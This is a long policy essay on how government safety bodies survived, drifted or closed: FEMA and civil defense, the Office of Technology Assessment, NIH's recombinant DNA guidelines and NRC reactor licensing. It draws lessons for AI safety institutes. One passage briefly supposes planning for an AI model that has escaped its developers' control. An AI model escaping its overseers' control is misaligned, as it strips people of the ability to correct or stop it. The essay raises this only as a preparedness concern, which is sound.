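FEMA sent communications equipment to Florida before Hurricane Andrew hit the state in August 1992. But the storm struck the local police, firefighters and emergency managers who were supposed to report the damage. State officials begged them to say what they needed, and they answered, "Send everything!" Three days after the storm, the county's emergency director asked on television where the cavalry was. President George H. W. Bush sent nearly 20,000 troops and put his transportation secretary, rather than FEMA's director, in charge.

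Congress then commissioned a study from the National Academy of Public Administration, which considered whether to abolish FEMA. *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* (Roberts, 2004) reports the study's findings that about 38% of FEMA's staff worked on national security, and that their division had been unwilling to use its advanced communications and transport equipment in natural disasters because this might reveal the equipment to an enemy. Dual use had apparently failed in the other direction, since equipment for a rare disaster went unused in a common one. A retired FEMA lawyer disputed this, telling Roberts that the agency had allowed such uses since 1984 and that its real problem was a lack of money and staff.

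James Lee Witt, who became director of FEMA in 1993, was the first to have run a state's emergency agency. He organized FEMA around "all hazards", an approach that puts tools useful in any disaster, such as warnings, communications and evacuation, ahead of preparations for one particular kind. Witt closed the national security division and moved more than a hundred defense and security staff to other duties. He sent supplies toward a hurricane's path before it made landfall and spent two days telephoning every member of Congress from nine flooded states. In 1993 Congress deleted the 1981 condition on civil defense money, and a year later it repealed the Civil Defense Act.

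### Reputation or readiness

Roberts argues that these changes gave FEMA a reputation, which he defines as a belief among politicians and the public that an agency can anticipate and meet the public's needs. FEMA drew its methods from the growing profession of emergency management. A single mission made its success easier to see, and politicians could take credit for fast relief. FEMA could then shape its own work even when its superiors wanted something else.

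His best evidence comes from the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The White House wanted a new national response plan centered on terrorism, and officials completed a 53-page draft in May 2003. State and local agencies disliked it, and the planners replaced it with eleven pages that fitted terrorism into the existing all-hazards procedures.

Some of Roberts's other evidence is weaker. He measures reputation partly by the tone of newspaper editorials, which shows that FEMA was popular but not that it performed well. He acknowledges that Witt had more relief money to distribute and that no catastrophic disaster struck during his eight years. Research he cites also found that presidents declared disasters more often in states that mattered to them politically. FEMA's influence also had limits. In 2003 it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, and its director no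 longer reported directly to the president.

Lucie (2019), in *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War*, writes that within about two years of the reorganization, FEMA had 4.5 positions left for preparing the nation's resources for a national security emergency. FEMA's head is still legally responsible for advising the president on how to mobilize industry and labor in a war, but the remaining staff and programs are scattered through the agency and nobody coordinates them. Lucie is less concerned about an all-out nuclear exchange than about a long war in which an enemy attacks American ports, factories and power grids. He thinks the break in continuity would make the old programs hard to restart, but concedes that new ones might benefit from not inheriting old technology and prejudices.

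The United States has not tried to rebuild these programs, so nobody knows how long it would take. Preparations for terrorism were a partial test. Between 1998 and 2001, a national commission looking for an agency to lead domestic security considered FEMA the natural choice. According to the commission's director of homeland security research, FEMA would have needed large new resources and a "culture shock". The agency had also declined to train local responders for attacks with weapons of mass destruction, although Witt says he later asked for the program and the attorney general refused.

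Lucie may overstate how much FEMA lost in 1993. The country had never built most of the shelters, and Congress had been refusing to pay for them since 1951. The agency mostly lost staff who knew the plans, along with their authority to coordinate other departments. Both are cheap to keep compared with shelters but take years to replace.

Roberts and Lucie largely describe the same process. FEMA's reputation let it choose its own work and also let it resist officials who wanted it to take up security again. An AI institute that became popular for certifying hospital software might likewise have enough support to refuse a government's request to return to catastrophic risks.

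### Hurricane Katrina and the attempt to close FEMA

In 2004, Roberts warned that the next major disaster would show what FEMA had lost by moving into the new department. Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005. The levees around New Orleans failed, most of the city flooded, and more than a thousand people died along the Gulf Coast. FEMA was slow to get food, water and buses to people who had taken refuge in the city's stadium and convention center. Its director, Michael Brown, resigned within weeks.

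The failure fits Roberts's warning, but FEMA had failed in similar ways during Andrew, when it was still independent. Both storms overwhelmed the local responders the federal plan depended on, so FEMA's place in the government cannot be the whole explanation. Congress responded in 2006 by making FEMA's head the president's principal adviser on emergency management and requiring that person to have experience in the field. After both hurricanes, a visible failure led to reform rather than closure, which fits Bernstein's view that scandals revive old agencies.

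The most serious attempt to close FEMA came in 2025, under President Trump, and did not follow a comparable disaster. David Richardson, who led the agency for part of that year, worked to eliminate it. He now says the administration has given up that goal, according to *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* (Hersher, 2026), though his account is only one participant's view. The most likely reason is that governors and members of Congress from both parties depend on federal relief.

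FEMA survived, but that did not protect the service it provides. In July 2026, Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* described an Associated Press finding that Trump was taking longer to approve disaster aid and that his refusals fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states. A panel he appointed has proposed a broad overhaul that would make aid harder for survivors to get and shift more of the burden to state and local agencies, according to the analysis in CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*.

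### What became of the original mission

Civil defense is mainly a case of mission drift. The drift started informally in the states, and from 1972 it was deliberate enough for political scientists to call it conversion. FEMA kept some value for civil defense's original purpose. If a nuclear attack came next year, its public warning systems and its plans for keeping the government running would help, but it could do little to shelter the population.

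Over the whole period, civil defense plans changed faster than anyone could carry them out, so rigid rules were not the main problem. The agency did become somewhat rigid in the 1950s, when it repeated its shelter request and kept its evacuation policy after the discovery of long-range fallout.

State governments got much of what they wanted from civil defense, and members of Congress could take credit for relief in their districts. This may have distorted how the government spent the money, but it was not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because no industry was behind it.

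Termination is harder to judge, because agencies closed while their work continued. The Federal Civil Defense Administration lasted less than eight years, its successor three, and the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency seven. A count of closures might include all three, but it would leave out the end of most preparations for nuclear attack in 1993 and 1994, which happened inside an agency that kept its name and soon became popular.

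### What an AI institute could copy

The all-hazards approach suggests an institute should look for daily work that uses the skills it would need in a catastrophe. An AI institute could investigate incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, test new models for hacking ability and help utilities fix the flaws it finds. Its staff would stay in practice, and the utilities would have a reason to defend its budget, as governors have defended FEMA's.

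This protects only the skills that the daily work uses. Evacuation planning survived because hurricanes also require it, but planning for wartime industry had no use in a flood and declined. Planning for a model that has escaped its developers' control may have few everyday uses, in which case an AI institute would need separate funding and regular exercises to keep that skill. A legal condition like the one from 1981 would help if someone enforced it, perhaps an outside auditor who asked every year what each routine project contributed to the original mission.

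The comparison with AI institutions is weakest on whether preparations can be left unattended. A concrete basement that blocked fallout in 1962 would still block it in 1982, and an inspector could update an old shelter survey by walking through the buildings. Tests of AI models go out of date much faster. A test meant to be difficult in December could already have been too easy after the advances of May 2026. The civil defense office of 1972 could suspend its shelter work and hope to resume it in a crisis. An AI institute that did the same would return with obsolete tests and few people who understood the new models, and it would have to negotiate access to those models during the crisis.

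## The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small agency that advised the US Congress on the likely effects of new technologies. It opened in 1974 and closed in 1995. If transformative AI comes late, a safety institute founded in 2023 would have to last about as long to still be open when it arrives. Like most safety institutes, OTA mainly produced advice, whereas civil defense offices stocked shelters and passed money on to the states.

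### An agency for early warning

Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, first proposed such an agency in 1967, when the environmental movement was drawing attention to the unexpected harm technologies could do. According to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, Congress finally acted because it distrusted Presidents Johnson and Nixon but depended on their officials for technical information. Critics feared the agency would become an "Office of Technology Harassment". The management writer Peter Drucker predicted a fiasco, and he and other opponents thought nobody could know a technology's long-term effects.

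The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 required the office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set the office's policies and appointed a director for up to six years. The office could not run laboratories or regulate anyone. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service report, gives the office's budget as $2 million in its first year and about $22 million in its last. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 from 1985, and contractors brought the total to about 200. The office produced about 750 publications, on subjects including lie detectors, hip fractures and nuclear proliferation.

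A full report usually took 18 to 24 months and cost about half a million dollars. It began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, normally with the agreement of the senior member from the other party. OTA's staff wrote a proposal, and the board decided whether to approve it. A small team then gathered evidence with the help of an advisory panel, whose members OTA chose partly because they disagreed. For a 1993 study of the cost of developing drugs, the panel included both activists and drug company officials. Reviewers inside and outside the office criticized the draft, and the board looked at the final version. OTA then gave the report to Congress and the public at the same time, as The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* notes. The report described several policy options and their likely consequences but did not recommend one.

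### From early warnings to committees' questions

Committee chairs mostly asked OTA about immediate problems because they needed help with the bills in front of them. As early as 1975, the departing chairman of OTA's advisory council complained that the office was neglecting the long-term effects it was supposed to study. OTA also received far more requests than it could handle, as Downs expected of any agency that provides its services for free.

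The office had a political problem as well, because board members had placed their own aides on its staff. Daddario, its first director, resigned in 1977 amid reports that Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's chairman, had forced him out to make room for an aide. Kennedy denied trying to take over the office, and Daddario denied that anyone had forced him out, but many conservatives never trusted OTA again.

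Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, took over the office and ended the board's control of hiring. By his own account, a senator threatened to halve the budget, and Peterson replied that he would rather have half the money and a credible organization. He then tried to give the office its own agenda. After asking more than 5,000 outsiders for advice, he and his staff drew up a list of large, forward-looking subjects, including water, food and disease prevention. The list also included a proposed study of population growth that mentioned contraception. Senator Orrin Hatch, a board member, objected strongly and accused Peterson of waste and ethics lapses. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half.

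Peterson's hiring reform lasted, but his attempt to set the agenda did not. His deputy later said that Peterson had been too committed an environmentalist to run the office objectively, so another director might have had more success with a similar agenda. But the 1972 law let the director start a study only in consultation with the board, and a single angry member had been able to make the job unbearable.

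His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, ran OTA until 1993 and kept it out of partisan fights. He mostly let the committees choose the subjects. This was mission drift, but it was mild because many of the reports stayed useful for years. When someone mailed anthrax to Congress in 2001, members looked for OTA's 1993 reports on weapons of mass destruction.

### What neutrality won and what it cost

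Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, attributes Gibbons's strategy to the office's position. A president's adviser serves one person and can do well by supporting that person's plans. OTA served both parties and many committees with conflicting aims, so taking sides in one report could lose it support it needed for the next. The strategy worked. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes a 1991 study by two Washington think tanks, which found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, largely because it avoided firm positions on policy.

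Bimber argues that the same neutrality left the office without strong defenders, since nobody could credit a political victory to reports that set out everyone's options. He also notes that OTA's role in lawmaking was "not as well formalized or institutionalized" as that of Congress's other support agencies.

A House debate in the Congressional Record, *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995), shows how much a formal role can matter. No procedure in Congress depended on a report from OTA. The Congressional Budget Office, however, had to estimate costs under a new law that let members challenge bills costing state and local governments more than $50 million. Republicans who were cutting Congress's budget therefore argued that the Budget Office needed to grow, and the House discussed how to find more money for it right after a vote on OTA.

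OTA was attacked for unwelcome technical findings even though it stayed neutral on policy. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Carter thought the chance of a working defense was too remote to serve as a basis for national policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, which was easier to attack than most because OTA had published it without its usual advisory panel. Gibbons had three analysts review it, and they advised him to keep it. Two longer reports followed, and Democrats used the second, from 1988, to cut the program. That year a news agency called OTA a "nonpartisan player" in a headline, while Senator Jesse Helms called its work on missile defense "pernicious and distorted".

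### How Congress closed it

In the November 1994 elections, Republicans won both chambers of Congress, taking the House for the first time in forty years. They had promised to cut spending and shrink Congress's staff. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, wanted to close one of Congress's own agencies to give his party the moral authority to cut deeper elsewhere. OTA was the easiest one to close. Its $22 million budget was less than 1% of Congress's $2.4 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995). Closing it would provide about a ninth of the $200 million that Senate leaders wanted to save.

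Supporters came close to saving it. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed moving OTA into the Library of Congress with a budget of $15 million. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) describes what happened in June. The House accepted Houghton's version by 228 to 201, then refused by 214 to 213 to put it into the spending bill. Democrats said that the Republican leadership had ignored two of their members who were trying to vote. After an uproar, the House voted again the next day and approved the plan by 220 to 204. (The Congressional Research Service's history wrongly reports that this rescue failed in the House.)

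The money would have come from the Library of Congress, and the Librarian fought the plan. On July 20, the Senate voted 54 to 45 to set aside a similar rescue plan by Senator Ernest Hollings, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a newsletter for social scientists. A week later, negotiators from the two chambers agreed to close OTA, which shut on September 29.

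Critics gave several reasons for closing OTA. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, thought its reports often arrived after Congress had made its decision. Julie Gorte, a former OTA employee, answered that the office worked on slow, hidden problems, which she called "termites in the basement", rather than on immediate threats. Many Republicans also thought the office was biased, and remembered its ties to Senator Edward Kennedy and its reports on missile defense. Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, praised OTA's staff but said that other agencies could do the same work. That was hard to reconcile with the bill's cuts to those agencies. Between 1994 and 1996, the staff of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, fell by 20%, and that of the Congressional Research Service fell by 13%.

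Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, conclude that the symbolism of the cut mattered far more than any complaint about OTA's work. The best evidence is that David Mason of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, testified to Congress that OTA did good and useful work and could be a model for other agencies, but should still close.

Supporters had a good financial argument. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on OTA's board, credited one report on the Social Security Administration's computers with saving $368 million, enough to run OTA for about seventeen years. Critics doubted such claims because other bodies were usually giving the same advice, but far smaller savings would still have justified the budget.

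### Why so few fought for it

Bimber's explanation needs some qualification. OTA did have defenders, including prominent Republicans, and they won over a majority of the House. Taking sides would probably not have saved it. Gingrich also ended public funding for the Democratic Study Group, an openly liberal caucus that produced research for members. If OTA had spent the 1980s helping Democrats, the new Republican majority would have had a stronger reason to close it. OTA's lack of any formal role in lawmaking seems to have mattered more than its neutrality.

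The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) offers a different explanation, that too few members of Congress ever used the office. Normally only committee chairs and the board could request a study, and they requested more than OTA could deliver. Ordinary members had little contact with it, and the many newcomers elected in 1992 and 1994 hardly knew it existed. The two explanations are compatible, since OTA had satisfied a small group of powerful users before an election removed many of them from power.

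Shockley (2012), in *Policy Networks and the U.S. Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies*, compares OTA with three other agencies that Congress tried to close in the 1980s or 1990s. Congress closed OTA, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board, but the National Endowment for the Arts survived. Shockley attributes its survival to an active network of institutions and organizations around it, which produced political support when the agency was in danger.

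The Endowment gives grants to arts groups across the country, so its supporters had money to lose. OTA consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year, but most were helping the office and probably lost little when it closed. An agency can therefore have many advisers without having a network of supporters. Shockley calls the explanation partial, and because only one of the four agencies survived, it is hard to separate the effect of the network from the Endowment's other differences. Congress also closed the Interstate Commerce Commission, even though truckers had defended it for decades.

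OTA's closure also shows that good design does not guarantee survival. It had a founding statute and a board divided equally between the parties, both of which are associated with longer lives in Lewis's data on agency closures. The model by Carpenter and Lewis would predict closure after a visible failure, but OTA closed without one. Its reputation was much better in 1995 than in 1977, when it survived.

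### What replaced it

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so in principle a single line in a spending bill could bring the office back. About fifty of its former employees went to work for the National Academies, which also advise the government on science. But the Academies usually seek a consensus among eminent scientists and often take even longer than OTA did.

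OTA's closest replacement developed within the General Accounting Office, which became the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004. Congress gave it $500,000 for a trial assessment in 2001, and in November 2002 it published a report on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. Outside evaluators praised the report but warned that an audit agency's culture was very different from what technology assessment required. GAO produced 16 assessments from 2002 to 2019, while OTA in its mature years had published 20 to 30 reports a year. In 2019 GAO set up a larger science and technology team with 49 staff and planned to expand it to as many as 140. Less than half of the team's resources went to technology assessment, because the team also audits federal science programs.

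Several members of Congress have tried to revive OTA or create something like it. AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004) and Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) report three of the failed attempts.

| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Amendment to replace some of OTA's lost expertise | House rejected it, 252 to 115 |
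| 2004 | Bill for an assessment center inside GAO | Did not advance |
| 2017 | Amendment to restart OTA | House rejected it, 236 to 191 |
| 2018 | Amendment to restart OTA with $2.5 million | House rejected it, 217 to 195 |
| 2019 | $6 million for OTA in the House's spending bill | Final law provided nothing |
| 2019 | Bill to rename OTA and make it faster | Did not advance |
| October 2026 | Bill for a Congressional Office of Technology | Introduced about two months before the end of the session |

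AI is now the main argument for reviving the OTA. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) warns that AI companies' lobbyists are offering draft bills to a Congress with too little expertise to judge them. Sean Casten, a sponsor of the October bill, says in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) that he can evaluate energy technologies but has no similar expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives.

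The bill seems designed to answer the old complaint that OTA was too slow. According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and might rely on scientists on leave from other jobs for up to a year. This could win it more users than OTA had. But it would make the office even less suited to early warning and more like the Congressional Research Service, where a two-week job once counted as a major project. Experts who left after a year would take much of what they had learned with them. The bill doesn't say how much money the office would get.

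The case against a separate office is stronger now than it was in 1995, because GAO has a team that does some of the same work. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, asked by Congress for advice, recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office for a science adviser. It did not evaluate reviving OTA. Graves and Schuman favor having both, with GAO studying federal programs and a smaller new office looking further ahead. That division makes sense if the new office can protect its time for looking ahead, which OTA was unable to do.

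### What advisory institutes can learn from it

OTA's history is most relevant to bodies that only test and advise, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It provides little evidence about licensing regimes, which companies can't ignore. It also can't show whether an institution loses support when a predicted disaster doesn't arrive, because OTA wasn't set up to prepare for one and Congress didn't close it for that reason.

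Such an institute may have even fewer users than OTA did, perhaps one minister and a handful of security officials, and an election could replace the politicians among them at once. A formal role would help, such as a rule that government departments must obtain the institute's test results before buying an AI model. A new minister could not then close the institute without changing how the government buys software. To keep these routine tests from crowding out other work, the institute could reserve a fixed share of its staff to study dangers that nobody has asked about. Peterson's experience suggests that its overseers should agree on the share before they see a list of subjects, since one subject on his list provoked the fight.

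Neutrality would also be harder for a safety institute than it was for OTA. OTA could offer several policies for reducing drug prices and leave the choice to Congress. A safety institute can likewise let ministers decide whether to restrict a model, but it can't soften a finding that the model helps amateurs make a pathogen. Some findings will therefore make enemies, and the resentment may last for years. Republicans still resented Carter's paper on missile defense eleven years later, at the time of the vote that closed OTA.

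An institute will need supporters who would lose something if it closed. Utilities that receive its warnings about flaws in their software would be safer allies than AI developers, provided they know the warnings come from the institute.

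## Approval regimes for genetic engineering and nuclear power

OTA could only advise Congress, but some institutions can block a project until they approve it. Two American examples began because experts feared a disaster. In the 1970s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, started to control experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. It relaxed most of these controls within about six years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed civilian reactors since 1975, increased its requirements and authorized no construction of new power reactors between 1978 and 2012.

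### Recombinant DNA, from pause to guidelines

By 1973, biologists could put foreign genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the biochemist Paul Berg recommended that scientists postpone certain experiments, that NIH appoint a committee to write guidelines, and that experts from around the world meet to discuss the risks (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

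Scientists observed the pause although no law required it. NIH created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974, according to a timeline from the National Academies. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards.

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a physical and a biological containment level, according to a review by the NIH official Bernard Talbot. The physical levels ran from an ordinary laboratory (P1) to a sealed building with airlocks (P4). Biological containment meant using bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. At the middle level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to be able to keep the foreign DNA alive in the wild. NIH also banned a few kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release into the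 environment.

An institution that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH funding. Companies that took no federal money were free to ignore them, though many complied.

Some politicians wanted more than guidelines. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and members of Congress proposed a national law. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, feared that conflicting local restrictions or an inflexible statute would stifle the research, and he insisted on guidelines instead. Congress was divided and passed no law.

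### Why the rules were easy to relax

NIH could relax the guidelines because scientists tested the danger directly. Experts who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with foreign genes in it. NIH researchers then gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a virus that causes tumors in rodents. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus.

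Such tests can change a careful person's mind much faster than quiet years can. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that engineered bacteria can spread disease, and a test would reveal the danger nine times out of ten if it were real. If the test finds nothing, the official's estimate should fall to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%

An official who assumed that the accident rate was constant but unknown, and initially estimated it at 5% a year, would need about ninety years without an accident to lower the estimate by as large a factor.

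The tiers of containment also helped, because they let NIH lower the requirements for a type of experiment one level at a time as the evidence improved, without deciding whether genetic engineering as a whole was safe. In 1976, a scientist who wanted to clone human DNA in *E. coli* needed either a sealed P4 laboratory or the most thoroughly tested of the weakened strains. By the early 1980s, NIH had exempted most work with the standard strain.

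Guidelines are easier to change than a statute, but the first revision took thirty months. The 1976 version contained no procedure for changing it, so any proposal to relax it could look like a violation. The secretary of health also wanted public hearings and more non-scientists on the committee. The new guidelines, which took effect in January 1979, allowed major changes if NIH gave public notice, discussed them at an open committee meeting and found that they posed no significant risk. Revisions were frequent after that. In 1982 the committee considered making the whole system voluntary, but decided to keep it mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

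The people who relaxed the rules had an interest in doing so, since NIH was paying for the research and many of the committee's members were biologists. But the later record supports their decision. Scientists have since done an enormous number of these experiments, and no known epidemic has come from one. The preparedness paradox explains little of this record, because most of the years without an epidemic came after NIH had removed the strictest precautions. The episode probably delayed the research by two or three years at most.

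### Gene therapy and newer dangers

As the original danger came to seem smaller, the committee turned to human gene therapy, which treats patients by changing the DNA in their cells. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California tried it on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his funding. The committee wrote standards for such trials, and in 1990 it approved the first authorized one, for a four-year-old girl with an immune disease. This conversion was useful because the committee already had the scientific expertise and was used to discussing risks in public.

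The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to approve each trial, and in 1997 NIH ended the committee's power to approve them. Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators found that researchers in similar trials had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious medical problems to NIH. The scandal gave the committee new importance for a while, as Bernstein's life cycle would predict. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's reviews of individual trials, renamed it, and broadened its task to advising on emerging biotechnologies. The FDA still reviews the trials, and local biosafety committees still oversee recombinant DNA work.

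Tightening the rules has been harder than relaxing them. In 2011, two research groups reported that they had made a deadly bird flu virus spread between ferrets through the air. Whether the guidelines covered an experiment depended on the technique used, so they could miss work that made a virus more dangerous simply by passing it from animal to animal. The government paused funding for some of this "gain-of-function" research in 2014, introduced a special review in 2017 and adopted a broader policy in 2024. Each of these measures left the older guidelines in place.

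President Trump changed the policy again in May 2025 with an order that cut off federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready, and required a plan for overseeing privately funded work. The White House missed its 120-day deadline for that policy. Starting in June 2025, NIH required local biosafety committees to publish their minutes. It also began a wider review of its biosafety rules.

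### How the NRC licenses a reactor

A company that wants to build a reactor must show the NRC that the design, site and operator meet its safety rules. Under the original procedure, the company obtained a construction permit first and applied for an operating license as the plant neared completion. Since 1989, a company has also been able to apply for a combined license that covers both, and a manufacturer can have a standard design certified in advance. NRC staff review the application and the plant's environmental effects, and the independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives its own opinion. Opponents can ask for a hearing on specific issues before the NRC decides.

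Getting approval from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can take years. Southern Company applied for a combined license for two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its application for design certification, although that figure includes much of the engineering. The NRC's staff took about three and a half years to approve the design, and the formal certification followed in 2023. Applicants also pay for the staff's time, normally at about $300 an hour.

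Delays late in a project can cost far more than these fees. If an owner has spent $5 billion on a plant and pays 8% interest, each additional year before the plant can sell electricity adds $400 million in interest. This made the old two-step procedure risky, because the NRC could demand changes after the owner had spent most of the money.

### Three Mile Island and the missing reactors

In March 1979 a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped. A presidential commission criticized the NRC for concentrating on licensing and sometimes putting the industry's convenience ahead of safety. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator, but President Carter kept the five-member structure and gave the chairman more power.

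After the accident, the NRC issued no operating licenses for most of a year. It then required better training, clearer control rooms and plans for evacuating nearby residents, and it applied many of these changes to partly built plants. Reactors that opened in the late 1980s had taken about twelve years to build, roughly twice as long as those that opened in the early 1970s. The NRC licensed dozens of reactors after the accident, but nearly all of them had received construction permits before it.

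Strict rules can't be the whole reason that US utilities stopped ordering new reactors. Utilities were cancelling orders well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because demand for electricity had been growing more slowly since the 1973 oil crisis and borrowing had become expensive. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978.

Later events point more strongly to poor economics. From 2012 the NRC approved combined licenses for fourteen large reactors, but companies have finished only the two at Vogtle, which cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The owners of two others, in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Companies never started building most of the rest, partly because natural gas had become cheap. NuScale's first customers, a group of utilities in the western United States, withdrew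 in 2023 when the expected price of the electricity rose. Large reactors under other regulators were also slow to build. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 took about eighteen years, and France's Flamanville 3 took seventeen.

Still, regulation and economics are hard to separate, because safety rules affect what a plant costs. In 2009, for instance, the NRC began requiring new designs to withstand the impact of a large aircraft, and the manufacturer of the Vogtle reactors had to change a design the NRC had already certified. The fourteen approvals show that companies could get a license, but not that the safety rules were worth their cost.

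Public opposition mattered most where opponents could use laws and regulations to block reactors. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required an evacuation plan for every nuclear plant, and the county and state governments refused to take part in one for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The NRC licensed Shoreham anyway in 1989, but its owner had already agreed to close it, and the plant, which cost about $6 billion, never operated commercially. In 1976, California passed a law blocking new reactors until the federal government had a way to dispose of their waste.

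The evidence suggests that poor economics did most to end new orders for nuclear plants, while changing rules and local opposition made the plants already under construction much more expensive. Building fewer nuclear plants also made people less safe, because utilities often burned coal instead, and air pollution from coal kills people every year.

### Was the NRC too close to industry?

Other critics think the NRC has been too lenient. Their best example is Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. In late 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year, because similar reactors had developed cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector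 general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the delay.

The case meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because a company pressed for a decision that went against the NRC's own safety concerns. But it is one decision, and the NRC tightened its inspections afterward, so it doesn't show that the industry controlled the agency's overall policy.

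The NRC could also be lenient with existing plants and strict with new ones. Its staff knew water-cooled reactors well and had written most of the agency's detailed rules with those reactors in mind. A company with a reactor cooled by molten salt or liquid metal had to explain why many of those rules did not fit and what should replace them. This ossification favored established designs, even if nobody intended it to.

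### Rewriting the rules

Congress tried to speed up the NRC with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The act required the agency to state in its mission that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and it reduced the fees for developers of advanced reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within eighteen months of an application, to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026, and to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. He dismissed one of the commissioners in June 2025.

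The largest piece came in July 2026, when the NRC proposed a 553-page rule. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the trade journalist Sonal Patel (2026) writes that it may be the agency's most important change to reactor licensing in a generation. The first major change to the NRC's reactor rules under the order became final only on October 22. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), this change lets applicants use test data from demonstration reactors that the energy and war departments have built, though applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their own design and site differ.

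Two other changes affect outside checks on the agency. Hearings on disputed applications have often taken years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a rule under which most should take about a year, partly because they will run alongside the technical review instead of after it. In November the NRC decided to limit the independent safety committee's reviews to important questions such as "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). That should save time on familiar designs, but the committee will have fewer chances to notice problems that staff wrongly class as routine.

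These accounts come from the NRC's own announcements, and the schedules are only targets. Early signs suggest that reviews can go faster. In December 2025, NRC staff finished a safety evaluation of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, about eighteen months after accepting the application.

The NRC has a founding statute, fixed terms and limits on how many commissioners can come from one party, which Lewis associated with longer lives for agencies. These features have helped it survive for more than fifty years, but they did not prevent a president from reshaping its rules and leadership within months. NIH changed its guidelines much earlier and in small steps, while the NRC left many of its rules in place for so long that politicians eventually demanded a general rewrite on a deadline. Rewriting the rules this way makes it harder to tell the useless requirements from the useful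 ones.

### Proposals to license frontier AI

Congress has considered several approval regimes for the most capable AI models but has enacted none. President Biden's reporting rule relied on existing law, but LawAI, a legal research organization, concluded that full licensing would almost certainly need a new statute. NIH had an easier task with genetic engineering because it funded much of the research it wanted to control. The government does not fund most frontier AI training, so it cannot control developers in the same way.

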